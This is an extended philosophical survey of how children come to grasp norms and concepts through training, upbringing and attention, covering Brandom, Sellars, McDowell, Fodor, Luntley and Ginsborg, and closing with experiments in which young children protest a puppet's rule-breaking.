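Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, explains the connections by what a speaker does in making a claim. She commits herself to something, and others can always ask whether she is entitled to that commitment. A girl who says that the car outside is red is committed to saying that it is coloured and can't also say that it is green. If her brother challenges her and she answers that she saw it from the window, she has given a reason. If he points out that she saw it at sunset, she may have to look again. To understand her claim, he must know what it commits her to, what would entitle her to it and what it is incompatible with. He doesn't need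 words such as "entails" or "incompatible" for this. Brandom thinks logical words like "if" and "not" let people say what they could already do.

Brandom and Sellars disagree about what a speaker must know to be entitled to a remark like "That's red". Both think a good inference must be available from the fact that this person says so in these conditions to the conclusion that something red is there. O'Shea explains that Sellars expects the speaker to know, at least implicitly, that she is reliable. Brandom is content if someone else can vouch for her. His version suits children better. A three-year-old has no views about her own reliability, but her grandmother may know that she always gets colours right and may look for a red car because the child has mentioned one.

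In another respect Brandom is much stricter with beginners. He writes that unless a speaker treats some inferences as good and others as bad, her utterances have no conceptual content. By this standard, a toddler who can only say "red" at fire engines has said nothing, and neither has the parrot. But her parents draw the conclusions that she can't. Her father says, "Yes, it's red, so it isn't the ambulance." This is a more detailed version of what Williams calls courtesy. The adults treat the child's word as a commitment and show her, many times a day, what would follow from it, so the word has a place among reasons in their conversation before she can give it one herself.

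Treating a learner as though she makes claims does not guarantee that she will ever make them. People say that a dog is asking for a walk or is sorry for what it did, but a dog treated this way for ten years still makes no claims.

### Who taught the first teachers?

A child gets her norms from her parents, who got them from theirs. If every learner needs a teacher who already grasps the norms, it is hard to see how the first norms could have arisen. Sellars seems especially open to this objection because his trainers reason from what children ought to say to what they themselves ought to do about it. The first human teachers could hardly have reasoned like that unless they already had a language.

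One reply is that the argument assumes there must have been a first teacher. French developed out of Latin, yet every native speaker of French learned it from people who spoke much as she does, and no Latin-speaking mother ever raised a French-speaking child. In the same way, there need never have been a generation with norms whose parents had none. But this shows only that norms need not have had a sharp beginning. Latin was already a language, so the example doesn't explain how creatures without norms came to have descendants with them.

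Brandom's people with the leaves do rather better, since they can correct one another without being able to state a rule. Nobody has to be the teacher, and everyone may be learning from everyone else. We can imagine apes getting partway to this. But a band of apes might also drive off any member that came near a certain tree, and we would want to know what makes this a penalty for a mistake rather than just something apes do. Brandom can't say that the beatings alone make the difference, since he argued that correctness is more than a regularity in what people punish.

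O'Shea suggests on Sellars's behalf that we can ask both how such behaviour came about and whether "ought" can be defined in terms that do not already contain it. O'Shea reads Sellars as thinking that an "ought" generalises a community's intentions, which its members would express by saying "we shall". A complete science could then explain, without using the word "ought", why people with such intentions speak, correct and teach as they do. It still could not replace the word, because telling someone that she ought to have said "yellow" does not predict or explain what she says. Jaroslav Peregrin, another philosopher in this tradition, has tried to give part of the explanation in evolutionary terms. O'Shea considers it an open question whether the whole programme can succeed. Sellars was not always so confident about a gradual account. In "Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man" (1962),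 he described the arrival of conceptual thought as a jump to something irreducibly new.

 

The problem is smaller if the two questions are kept apart. A will can explain how a woman came to own a farm, even if nobody knows how land first became property. Likewise, Sellars and Williams can explain how a child enters an existing practice without explaining how practices began. But they say that the practice is what makes the child's training more than conditioning, so they still need to explain what a practice has that a troop of mutually conditioned apes lacks. Brandom answers that members of a practice give and ask for reasons. That is a real difference, but his answer describes norms in terms of other norms and does not explain where norms came from.

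### What changes in the child

The other main objection, which the Warwick notes raise against Williams, is about the child herself. If she has normative abilities because the masters treat her as having them, then she is inside the palace only because the people who live there speak of her as inside it. The notes call this odd, and ask what makes a pupil apt to respond to the courtesy. Some learners respond and others don't, so they must differ in some way that the courtesy did not create.

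The question is a good one, but the complaint attributes more to Williams than she says in the quoted passage. Her claim there is that the status of a naive learner's *utterances* depends on the masters, not that a master's abilities consist in other people's opinion of them. If the novice makes requests "only by virtue of a courtesy", presumably a master can make them without it. So Williams has explained how a toddler can ask for milk before she has mastered asking, but she doesn't explain there how the toddler comes to need the courtesy less.

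Another set of University of Warwick notes, *some extra thoughts re ‘training’*, makes the same point against training in general. They report that Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, in a reply to Brandom, dismiss the appeal to training as vacuous. Fodor wanted an explanation of how children learn, and thought philosophers who talk about training only describe what people do.

Sellars and Brandom can at least say what the change consists in. The child begins to correct other people and then herself, and she can withdraw a claim or give a reason for it, like the five-year-old in the comparison with the parrot. These abilities don't depend on what her parents think of her, and her parents can find out whether she has them. As she acquires them, the adults also stop finishing her sentences and start holding her to what she says. Similarly, a contract binds an eighteen-year-old but not a child of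 six. The law gives the signature its new force, but lawmakers chose an age by which most people can understand what they are signing.

This also explains why nobody can date the moment of mastery. If Sellars is right that the child gropes in many directions at once, no single new response makes her a speaker. Her "red" at eighteen months and her "red" at five years may sound the same and have the same immediate cause, the colour of the fire engine, but at five she also has the other abilities that make it a claim.

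A critic can still ask whether these further abilities are more than trained responses. When the boy says "No, it's yellow", he is responding to his sister's words much as he once responded to the banana. Sellars would agree. He includes responses to other people's sentences among the patterns a speaker acquires, and in the deliberately simplified account he gives in 1974, thinking just is verbal activity that functions in these ways. For him, the right sort of conditioning, carried out by people who know the rules, can produce a thinker without any further ingredient. This directly answers anyone who believes that conditioning can produce only accord. It will not satisfy philosophers who think that a person who has learned to give reasons has also come to see them, and that a list of her new abilities leaves this out.

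## McDowell: upbringing as the acquisition of a second nature

In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell writes that a decent upbringing opens a child's eyes to reasons that were there before she could recognize them. He often uses the German word *Bildung* for upbringing, and says that the abilities it gives her become second nature. He introduced this idea to solve a problem about perception.

### From perception to upbringing

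A woman looks out of the window and comes to believe that it is snowing. What she sees seems to justify her belief, but it is hard to say how. One thing justifies another through its content. For example, the claim that white flakes are falling supports the conclusion that it is snowing. A pattern of light on her retina has no such content, so it can cause a belief but not support one. McDowell follows Sellars in saying that a claim is in "the space of reasons" when people can justify it, challenge it and use it to justify other claims. He agrees with Sellars that a bare sensation is not in that space. The American philosopher Donald Davidson concluded that only beliefs can justify other beliefs, and that experience merely causes some of them. The British philosopher Crispin Wright explains in *Human Nature?* that McDowell also rejects this view, because he thinks beliefs with only causal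 links to experience could not be about the world at all.

McDowell's solution is that experience already has content. The woman sees that it is snowing, and she then judges that it is snowing. She can't choose what she sees. In McDowell's example of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which the philosopher Paul Pietroski (1996) mentions, two lines look unequal even to someone who knows that they are the same length. But the woman can refuse to believe what she sees, so her experience gives her a reason that she can weigh.

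It follows that a baby at the same window does not see the snow as her mother does, since she has no concepts for her experience to draw on. McDowell says she is sensitive to her surroundings in a different way. Wright objects that by the same argument a baby could not feel pain as an adult does, although we don't ordinarily think pain depends on having the concept of pain. He suggests that the mother and the baby could have the same experience, but only the mother can take it as showing that it is snowing. If so, upbringing would teach a child to use her experience as a reason without changing the experience itself.

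McDowell's solution faces a more general obstacle. Seeing is a natural process, which we share with cats. If nature includes only what the sciences explain by laws, and such laws can't explain how people respond to reasons, then it seems that seeing could not involve reasons. McDowell agrees that understanding a thought through the reasons for it differs in kind from bringing an event under a law. But he argues that nature also includes what an animal becomes in the course of its normal upbringing, and human beings normally grow up to speak and give reasons. So responding to reasons is natural, even though natural science doesn't describe it.

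Pietroski illustrates the difference in kind with Holmes and Watson, who look at the same scene. Only Holmes judges that a snake killed the victim, but Watson changes his mind when he sees Holmes's reasons. Pietroski thinks it would be incomplete to say only that the surroundings control the two men's thoughts differently, since Holmes did not get his belief from "some conditioned reflex". That description omits the fact that the marks on the victim's skin are evidence of a snake. A law connecting such marks with such beliefs might predict what Watson will think, but it would predict this just as well if the marks were evidence of nothing.

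McDowell repeated the argument in a 1999 lecture in Münster. Willaschek (2000) published the lecture in *Reason and Nature*, with criticisms from students and colleagues and McDowell's replies. There McDowell admits that he had made the contrast too simple, because laws are also a poor way to understand much of what animals do. This makes it easier to accept that nature is broader than law, but harder to say what is special about reason.

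### Bald naturalism and rampant platonism

McDowell rejects two positions that equate nature with what scientific laws explain. One is bald naturalism, which tries to reconstruct reasons from scientific concepts, as Skinner did when he explained rule-following by reinforcement. Wright doubts that this could work, because even if we found the brain states that are a woman's beliefs and desires, and showed how they cause her to act, we would not have explained how they make her action reasonable.

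Pietroski thinks a milder naturalism is possible. Psychology may have rough laws, which hold only when other things are equal, and these might be enough to make minds part of nature. He asks what would then separate McDowell from the bald naturalist, apart from not wanting to build theories. One answer is that Brandom's point about regularities also applies to rough laws, since they describe what people usually do, not what they have good reason to do.

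A rampant platonist puts reasons outside nature. On this view, the space of reasons would have the same structure whatever human beings were like, and we are lucky to have a special power to detect it. McDowell denies that recognizing reasons depends on luck or a special power, but he shares the platonist's realism, the view that the demands of reason exist whether or not anyone notices them. He calls his position naturalized platonism. In one of the Münster replies, he says that we can understand these demands and our ability to recognize them only in relation to each other.

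### Aristotle's pupil

McDowell models his account of upbringing on Aristotle's account of how people become good, in the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle says that the virtues arise in us neither by nature nor against it. Nature makes us able to receive them, and habit completes them. Schuringa (2022), in *Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks*, points out that Aristotle is answering a question from Plato's *Meno*, whether virtue comes by teaching, practice or nature, and that his answer gives all three a part.

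McDowell follows the philosopher Myles Burnyeat's reading of Aristotle. A pupil first learns *that* certain actions are good, by doing them many times and coming to enjoy them. Gradually she also becomes able to say *why* they are good. Her desires change along with her judgment, so she ends up wanting to do what she sees she should do. Aristotle calls the result *phronēsis*, or practical wisdom.

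Practical wisdom requires judgment as well as a habit of doing good things. Schuringa borrows an example from the philosopher Susan Wolf. A generous person has to judge when a situation calls for giving, because giving when it doesn't is extravagant and refusing when it does is stingy. A brave person has to judge when something is worth the danger. Wolf says that both need to know what is important.

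McDowell extends this model from ethics to all conceptual thought. Practical wisdom lets a person find her way around one region of the space of reasons, while a child enters the whole space by learning her first language. He calls a language "a store of historically accumulated wisdom about what is a reason for what". For example, a child who learns to talk about the weather also learns that dark clouds are a reason to expect rain, and that rain is a reason to take a coat. She inherits these connections from earlier speakers, and her generation can revise them.

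McDowell adds that being at home among reasons takes more than tendencies to change one's mind in response to particular things. A person must also be able to step back and ask whether she *ought* to find something persuasive. Conditioning can produce the tendencies, so if McDowell can distinguish upbringing from conditioning, it is probably by this further ability.

### Learning to share

A three-year-old girl gives half her biscuit to another child, and her mother praises her. After a few weeks of this she shares often, and Skinner could explain her sharing by the praise alone. At six, she sees a boy drop his lunch in a puddle and gives him half her sandwich, though no adult is watching. If someone asks her why, she says he had nothing to eat.

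A follower of Skinner could say that other children's hunger has become a stimulus for sharing, and that the girl no longer has to be praised every time to keep up the habit. McDowell would say that the boy's hunger was a reason to share all along, and that the girl can now see it as one. He also denies that her reason should be split into a belief that the boy is hungry and an independent desire to help. In his view, a generous child and a mean one see the same lunch break differently.

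Suppose the next day the boy asks for half of a peanut butter sandwich, and the girl knows that peanuts make him ill. If she has learned only to share with hungry children, she will give it to him, but if his need is her reason for sharing, she will refuse for the same reason she shared before. More conditioning could teach her this exception, and many others, so her refusal doesn't prove much. But she may notice that the boy throws his own lunch away every day, and wonder whether his hunger is still a reason to give up half of hers. She is then asking whether she is right to feel inclined to share. Skinner's theory might predict when she will ask such questions, but it has no standard by which any answer would be right.

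Her upbringing does not guarantee that she will get the answer right. A boy whose parents taught him that hungry people have only themselves to blame will walk past them just as naturally, and think he has good reason to. Christoph Jedan, one of the Münster critics, argued that an Aristotelian has to allow for many second natures and may have no way to choose between them. McDowell agrees that there are many, and that vices are second nature as much as virtues. But he never meant that being second nature makes a way of thinking correct. To find out whether it is, we have to think about sharing and hunger themselves, starting from the outlook we already have. He compares us to a sailor who must repair his ship while afloat in it, an image he takes from the philosopher Otto Neurath.

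*Unbounded Naturalism* objects that an upbringing like this leaves people little room to reflect critically on their own framework. Schuringa discusses a case that suggests otherwise, from the philosopher Jonathan Lear's account of the Crow people of North America. Much of traditional Crow life was about warfare with rival nations, and an important part of courage was "counting coups", which included laying claim to territory in front of the enemy and being ready to die rather than give it up. When white people's encroachment ended this warfare, nothing could count as a coup any more. On Lear's reconstruction, the Crow chief, Plenty Coups, came to see courage in daring to listen to difficult messages, and he recommended that his people centre their lives on education. Schuringa thinks the chief's practical wisdom survived the collapse of the outlook he grew up with. Someone who had only been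 trained to respond to the old occasions for courage would not have known how to be courageous once those occasions were gone.

### Is the account too thin?

Wright accepts that children acquire these abilities through an ordinary upbringing, but he doesn't see how this helps against the rampant platonist, who can say that such an upbringing awakens an extraordinary power. If every child learned to read minds at the age of six, after a few lessons at school, people would find the ability ordinary, but it would still be mysterious.

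McDowell also says that the demands of ethics are not alien to the contingencies of human life. Wright thinks this may mean only that what is good for people depends on their needs, which any platonist can accept. Or it may mean that different moral principles would have been correct if human life had been different. A platonist would deny this second claim, but McDowell would have to argue for it. His account is also supposed to cover logic, where the claim has no plausible counterpart, since few people think that contradictions would be true if we had different needs.

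Pietroski doubts that children *learn* to be rational. McDowell writes that nothing occult happens to a human being in ordinary upbringing, but the same is true of puberty, and nobody teaches a boy to have a deeper voice. The boy needs a proper diet, but his voice deepens mainly because of his genes. Children might become rational in much the same way, when the relevant part of their genetic endowment takes effect. Adults' praise and correction would then support this development, as food supports puberty, without teaching children to reason.

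In one of his Münster replies, McDowell makes the same comparison. He says that coming to respond to reasons is like acquiring secondary sexual characteristics, in that both are part of normal human maturation. This helps him show that responding to reasons is not supernatural, since nobody thinks puberty is, but it does not answer Pietroski. A better answer is that well-fed children in Lisbon and Osaka go through the same puberty but grow up with different languages and different ideas about when to share. So culture must supply much of what is in a person's second nature, though it might not supply the capacity to have one. McDowell goes further and doubts that we can make sense of a creature that was at home in the space of reasons from birth. That would mean the ability to respond to reasons needs a history, but Pietroski does not see why.

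Pietroski also doubts McDowell's appeal to language. He says that linguists have learned a great deal about the sounds, grammar and meanings of human languages, in Noam Chomsky's sense of "language", but that this has shed little light on how a mere animal becomes rational. He concludes that McDowell must mean something else by the word. If McDowell means whatever it takes to be at home among reasons, the claim that children become rational by learning a language is true but uninformative.

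McDowell could make his claim more informative by borrowing from Brandom, who says in some detail what a child must be able to do with the word "red" before she understands it. But McDowell told his Münster critics that he was not happy with explaining content in terms of inference. He thinks the first standard to mention is a simpler one, that it is correct to judge that something is a chair if it is a chair. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't help explain how a child comes to judge anything.

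### First nature and second

Four of the students at Münster, Mischa Gubeljic, Simone Link, Patrick Müller and Gunther Osburg, asked McDowell how second nature grows out of first nature, the nature a child is born with. In *Mind and World*, he had written that second nature has a "foothold in the realm of law", because it depends on the potential of a normal human organism. The students asked whether science can describe this potential. If it can, as it can describe a baby's potential to walk, then a process governed by laws somehow produces abilities that laws do not govern. If it can't, then the newborn already has something that laws don't explain.

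They also asked how we could tell which parts of an upbringing are governed by laws of nature, since a child uses some concepts while learning others. When the mother smiles at her daughter for sharing, for example, is the smile a reinforcement or a lesson?

McDowell replied that he regretted the remark about a foothold, and that he needed only the "bare invocation of *Bildung*", not a detailed story about how it connects with natural laws. In another reply, he says that an event conforms to a law only under some description. If so, the mother's smile could be a reinforcement under one description and a lesson in generosity under another, and we would not have to choose between them. McDowell does not apply the point to upbringing, and he leaves open whether laws govern everything we do under some description. But the point suggests that showing that a lesson worked by conditioning does not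 by itself show that it was only conditioning.

The philosopher David Forman thinks the trouble lies in the Aristotelian model itself. McDowell holds that our conceptual capacities are autonomous, meaning that we can't reduce them to anything we could understand without them. He hoped Aristotle's model would reassure us that such capacities can still be natural. Forman argues that it instead makes us worry about how anyone could acquire them.

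Two learners illustrate this worry. Aristotle's pupil can already talk. When her father says "He was here first", she understands him, and with practice she can turn a half-grasped reason into a settled part of her character. A child learning her first words cannot yet grasp reasons even partly. If her concepts grow out of earlier habits, they seem to depend on something simpler after all, and if they don't, habituation does not explain where they came from. McDowell's extension of the model from ethics to language therefore leads back to Luntley's dilemma.

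### A reminder, not a theory

McDowell answers most of these critics by saying that he never offered a theory. He follows Wittgenstein in thinking that a philosopher's job is often to remind people of something familiar. Someone who asks how thought can be about the world at all, he says, usually holds assumptions that would make it impossible, so she needs to give up an assumption rather than find an explanation. Here the assumption is that everything natural is a matter of laws, and he thinks a reminder that people acquire second natures should be enough to dislodge it. He calls this therapy, and accepts that a new puzzle may appear as soon as the old one has gone. Wright finds the treatment "almost wholly unsatisfying". He thinks that someone who can't see how the natural world could contain demands of reason will not be helped by hearing that children normally learn about them.

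The reminder shows that we can deny that laws explain our responses to reasons without calling those responses supernatural. But it doesn't show how upbringing differs from conditioning, because McDowell grants that animals have second natures too. Rolling over on command can be second nature to a dog. He says that a dog's second nature is just like its first except in how it originates, and that we understand the trick much as we understand a dog pricking up its ears at a noise. So sharing may already be second nature to the girl at three, when she does it for her mother's smile. She is different at six because she can see the boy's need as a reason and ask whether it is a good one. McDowell describes this ability well, but he does not explain how three years of smiles and corrections could have produced it.

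In *Mind and World*, McDowell wrote that human beings "are born mere animals" and turn into thinkers as they mature. On this view, a baby's first lessons are much like a puppy's, and something has to change later for the baby to become a thinker. Schuringa notes that McDowell has since repudiated the sentence. Rödl and Bakhurst also object to the idea that human life begins with a stage before reason. If they are right, the baby's lessons differ from the puppy's from the start, because the baby is already a different kind of learner.

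## What the learner must already bring

In *Guiding or drilling?*, Bax takes an example from the philosopher Stanley Cavell. A father points at a cat and says "kitty", and his small daughter repeats the word. A week later she strokes a piece of fur and says "kitty" again. Cavell thinks the father should be pleased, because she would never learn to talk if she never made such leaps.

Nobody had rewarded the child for saying "kitty" to fur. Cavell says that we can teach a child to talk only if she naturally follows us, for example by looking where we point, and wants to follow us, for example because she prefers a smile to a frown. But a dog also prefers a pat to a slap, so a wish for approval can't explain why teaching a child is more than conditioning her with rewards. Bax looks instead to the trust that, according to Wittgenstein, children place in adults before they have any reason to.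 She argues that to go along with someone, a baby must already distinguish herself from other people and take them to be like her.

Philosophers disagree about how much more than this a child must bring to her first lessons. Fodor took the most extreme position, that she must already have the concepts themselves.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor's argument depends on his view that learning a concept can only mean forming a hypothesis and testing it. A girl who guesses that people use "red" for red things must already be able to think of things as red. The University of Warwick notes on training point out that she also needs this ability to check her guess, since she has to recognize that a tomato confirms it.

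The argument seems to prove too much. Few people believe that babies are born with the concept of a carburettor, though Fodor was once prepared to say so. The obvious reply is that children can learn in ways other than guessing and checking. The American psychologist Susan Carey described one, which she called bootstrapping, in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five", but if someone asks them for two blocks they grab a handful. They know the list only as a rhyme, in which the words are placeholders for numbers they can't yet think about. Over many months they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". At some point they notice that the next word in the list goes with a group that has one more thing in it, and then they can use the rest of the list too.

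Fodor's defenders answer that a child who notices this pattern must already be able to think of one group as having one more thing than another. That is true, but she can notice it without having the concept of seven. If Carey is right, children start with something, but much less than Fodor supposed.

Luntley thinks training faces the same problem, and also states it in a form that covers every kind of skill. If a child can't yet do something, her training has to begin with doing something else. Why should repeating that, even thousands of times, teach her to do what she couldn't do before?

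### Learning one thing by practising another

Luntley's answer starts with ordinary skills. A child on her first bicycle can't balance, so telling her to concentrate on balancing is useless. A sensible parent runs behind with a hand on the saddle and tells her to ride straight towards a point ahead, keeping her eyes on it. She can more or less do this, and by repeating it she learns to balance. Similarly, a tennis coach may teach a topspin forehand by having a pupil practise how she places her front foot.

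The new skill can be more than the old ones added together. In another of Luntley's examples, an archer practises keeping her shoulders low, because this makes her draw the bow with her back muscles rather than her arm. Once she keeps them low without thinking, she begins to feel what her back is doing. Later she can draw with her back whatever position her shoulders are in. Practice has made the first skill second nature, freeing her attention for something she could not have noticed before.

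Luntley therefore explains learning mainly by the learner's capacity for attention. He thinks a person can attend to something without having a concept of it, and he hopes to answer Fodor this way. He also thinks attention reaches only a little beyond what the learner has already mastered. If it reached no further, she could never learn anything new, and if it had no limits, learning would take almost no time. He points out that Wittgenstein's teacher directs the child's attention to the slab, which is possible only if the child can already attend. On this view, rewards and corrections help a learner who is already looking for what to do next.

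Luntley admits that people who take up archery understand a good deal about what they are doing, but he thinks his model does not depend on this. Animals also attend to things, but he argues that a hunting animal attends to what will satisfy its needs, whereas human attention is restless and looks for new patterns. The contrast may not be so sharp, since kittens also explore new objects, such as cardboard boxes, that don't meet any obvious need.

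The Warwick notes raise a better objection. Attention may help a tennis player notice a new way of hitting the ball, but it doesn't tell her that this is the right way. A cyclist can tell she has made a mistake when she falls off, but a child who says that an orange is red gets no such physical sign. If the child can tell that she has used the word correctly only by applying the concept of red, she must already have the concept. She seems to need a simpler sense of being right that she could have before she has the concept.

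### Forty-two comes next

Ginsborg (2011) tries to describe this simpler sense in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*. She imagines a girl who can recite the numbers well into the hundreds and has just learned to count by twos. The girl says "40" and then "42", and someone asks her whether she shouldn't have said "43". If she learned to count by twos by doing sums, she can answer that 40 plus 2 is 42. But perhaps she learned by listening to other people say "2, 4, 6, 8" and joining in, and doesn't understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" She may still be surprised by the suggestion of 43 and insist that 42 comes next.

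Ginsborg thinks this girl is making a claim about what she ought to say. The girl takes "42" to fit what she said before, without basing this on a rule. Ginsborg calls what she is claiming primitive normativity. In the same way, a child sorting green things into a box may feel that the green spoon belongs there and the blue one doesn't, before she has the concept of green.

A parrot could do the sorting too, and Ginsborg explains the parrot's success and the child's in the same way. Suppose a trainer teaches a parrot the word "green" using only green things that are opaque and inedible. A typical parrot will go on to say "green" when it sees a green apple or a translucent green cup. The examples fitted "green, opaque and inedible" equally well, so the training didn't settle this. It is simply how parrots go on. It is likewise part of human nature to go on from 40 to 42 after this sort of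 training, but the child, unlike the parrot, takes her response to be appropriate. Her nature, not her sense that it is appropriate, leads her to say "42", and because it does, "42" rather than "43" strikes her as fitting.

Ginsborg's girl already sees the numbers as belonging together, so she is better placed than the parrot to learn what they have in common. Ginsborg doesn't claim to refute the view that the girl only has a pleasant feeling, perhaps because she expects a smile, or the view that she already grasps the rule and just can't put it into words. But the first view gives her only what the parrot has, and it is then hard to see why more counting should ever lead her to grasp the rule. On the second, she needed to grasp the rule in order to count by twos, so counting can't be how she comes to grasp it.

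Ginsborg also uses this idea to answer Kripke. Meaning addition by "plus", she says, is being disposed to give the sum and to take each answer as fitting one's earlier answers. A person who forgets to carry and says that 68 plus 57 is 115 has made a mistake, because 115 is not what she is disposed to regard as appropriate. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, but if it stays solid because the water is already saturated, it hasn't made a mistake.

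The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 also finds his answer fitting, and may be just as sure of it as the girl is of hers. Ginsborg can allow that he is faithful to a rule of his own. She says that someone who meant quaddition by "plus" would be right, given that meaning, to say that 68 plus 57 is 5. But 5 still would not fit that person's earlier answers, and 1004 does not fit the pupil's. In her later article on going on, Ginsborg says that this is the basic way he goes wrong, and that it need not involve breaking any rule. If we ask what entitles us to prefer our sense of what fits to his, she answers that 1002 does fit, and that we don't have to give up this judgment just because someone could disagree with it.

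Whether or not that satisfies a sceptic, the pupil shows that a sense of fit is not enough for initiation. He has one, but it leads him to respond differently from everyone else. A child must also find roughly the same things fitting as her teachers do.

*Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?* asks whether Ginsborg's idea can answer Fodor, and distinguishes two versions of it. In one, the girl has no conception of what makes "42" fitting, and in the other she has only a local one. The article understandably rejects the first version. If the girl has no conception of what makes "42" fit, her conviction looks like a feeling that happens to accompany the word. But if she has some conception, we can ask where she got it, which is Fodor's question again.

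Ginsborg's best reply is probably that we often judge that something fits without being able to say why. A person who knows nothing about music can hear that a tune has stopped one note too soon. This is more than a feeling, because she can say which note would complete the tune and may be annoyed with the pianist. But the reply does not explain how anyone comes to have such a sense, which Ginsborg treats as something children bring to their lessons.

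### Is there a stage before reason?

A girl who can count to a few hundred has already learned a great deal from other people. Rödl and Bakhurst are interested in much younger children, and they doubt that human life begins with a period of blind conformity. In *Training, Transformation and Education*, Bakhurst (2015) agrees with Rödl that Williams's account of training poorly fits what happens between parents and infants. For example, a baby in a high chair might drop her spoon, look at her mother and wait, then drop it again when her mother picks it up. The baby started this game, and it is unclear which of them, if either, is training the other.

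Bakhurst draws on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's account of how babies learn to point. A baby reaches for a toy that is too far away. Her mother sees what she wants and gives it to her. After a while the baby reaches differently, so that her mother will see, and the movement has become a gesture. As with Williams's novice, what the baby does has a meaning for someone else before it has one for her. But she turns it into a gesture herself, without being drilled.

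He also draws on the American psychologist Michael Tomasello, who thinks that children begin to act jointly with another person around their first birthday, and that by about three they also understand norms that hold for a whole group. Bakhurst says that the earlier stage is marked by negotiation rather than training. If so, training does not turn a "normatively inept creature" into a member of the group, because by the time children learn the group's norms they have been cooperating with people for two years. Followers of Wittgenstein may find this harder to add to their view than it sounds. Scarafone (2018), in *What do we know when we learn the meanings of words?*, argues that there are important tensions between Wittgenstein and Tomasello.

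Bakhurst thinks that facts like these should make McDowell revise his picture of a mere animal who becomes a thinker. Rödl thinks the picture is wrong. When a baby and her father look at a dog together, each is aware that they are both looking at it. Rödl regards this shared awareness as a form of rational consciousness, which only human beings have. A father who teaches his daughter the word "dog" relies on this awareness, so the lesson can't be what first makes her rational.

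Moll and Kern (2020), in *Learning from another*, argue for a similar conclusion. They say many psychologists and philosophers treat human learning as animal learning with something added, such as the ability to learn general truths, to enter into a special relation with a teacher, or to reflect on what one knows. Moll and Kern ask how a child gets this extra ability. She can't have acquired it by human learning, because it is supposed to be what makes her learning human. They conclude that human learning, which is how an immature human being becomes a mature one, has these features from the beginning rather than as an addition.

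An opponent could say that the extra ability evolved. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, whose work Moll and Kern discuss, think that human infants are adapted to learn general knowledge from adults who make eye contact, raise their eyebrows and speak in a high voice. Another psychologist, Cecilia Heyes, thinks that people and animals mostly learn by the same mechanisms, and that human cultures have developed some special techniques, such as copying the farmer with the biggest crops. Neither theory is circular, though either could be false. Moll and Kern have a stronger case when they say that the three abilities belong together and that theories which add them one at a time don't explain why.

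Belonging to a rational species is also different from being able to reason. A newborn kitten belongs to a species that can see, but its eyes are shut for about the first week. Rödl therefore needs to show that a baby who looks at a dog with her father is already using her reason, and not just doing something that will help her to reason later. *On Learning, Playfulness, and Becoming Human* (2018) finds this implausibly intellectual and suggests that we think of the baby as playing. A game of peekaboo has an order, and a baby who has played it often may squeal just before the face comes back. She and her father keep the game going together, though she need not have any thoughts about what they share.

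This seems a better description of a one-year-old. Most of Rödl's objection still holds, because the baby isn't being drilled even if she isn't yet reasoning.

### The puppet who plays it wrong

These accounts lead us to expect different things of a young child who sees someone else make a mistake. If training only attaches responses to rewards, she should take no interest in the mistake unless adults have rewarded her for noticing mistakes. If Sellars and Williams are right that adults hold the norms first, we might expect her to learn the norms adults mean to teach her, and to start correcting others rather late. Ginsborg would expect her to have a sense of what fits after only a few examples. Rödl would expect her to see a new activity as something "we" do as soon as she shares it with an adult.

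Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested two- and three-year-olds. An experimenter taught each child a simple new game and played it with them. Then a puppet, worked by a second experimenter, asked to join in and made a mistake. In other trials the puppet did the same thing in a situation where it wasn't a mistake. Both age groups more often protested, criticized the puppet or tried to teach it when it had broken a rule. The three-year-olds were more explicit about what it had done wrong.

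The comparison shows that the children did not simply dislike what the puppet did. Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009), in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, made the same point by varying the location. They used familiar objects in the ordinary way in one place and gave them a special role in a game in another, much as a saucepan might be for cooking in the kitchen and a helmet in the garden. When a third party used an object in the ordinary way, three-year-olds objected mainly if it was in the place for the game.

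Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) point out that children might follow rules to please adults or avoid trouble, but that this doesn't explain why they would reprimand someone else. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) describe the children's conclusions as "agent-neutral", meaning that the children apply the rule to anyone who plays.

No experiment on three-year-olds can rule out a Skinnerian explanation, since they have all spent three years with adults. Their parents may have praised them for telling their brothers and sisters how to do things, and the habit may have spread to puppets. But it would have to be an unusual habit, because the child responds differently to the same movement depending on whether the puppet has joined the game, and she does this with a rule she learned a few minutes ago. The simplest description of the habit is that she responds to mistakes.

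In the first experiments, the adults helped the children with phrases such as "this is the way it goes". In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt and his colleagues found that three-year-olds still treated a new action as the right one when the adult neither used such language nor behaved like a teacher. The children's judgment depended on whether the adult seemed to be doing something familiar or making it up on the spot. So the eye contact and raised eyebrows that Csibra and Gergely emphasize don't seem to be necessary here.

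In 2016, Marco Schmidt, Lucas Butler and colleagues went further. They reported that three-year-olds who had seen an adult do something just once, with no sign that it was the correct thing to do, objected when a puppet did it differently. The children had invented a norm, which is a problem for the view that children only absorb the norms their teachers already hold. But Williams could reply that the finding also shows why children need teachers. A child who infers a rule from every action she sees will usually be wrong, and she depends on people who know the practice to find out which of her rules are real.

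The tendency extends beyond children in a few Western cities. Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues (2022) taught a new sorting game to 376 children aged five to eight from eight societies, some of them small-scale. In every society, children stepped in more often when another child seemed to be breaking the rules than when the other child was following them. How often they stepped in, and how, varied a good deal.

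### What a protest can show

Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question how much these experiments reveal about whether children understand norms. A child may complain when her father skips a page of her bedtime story because she expected and wanted to hear it, without thinking that he has broken a rule. Perhaps the children with the puppet had also just come to expect the game to go a certain way. The control trials don't rule this out, because the children had no such expectation in those trials. Expectation alone is a weaker explanation for why three-year-olds try to teach the puppet, since people don't usually give lessons to things that merely surprise them. The doubt is more serious for two-year-olds, whose protests were less explicit.

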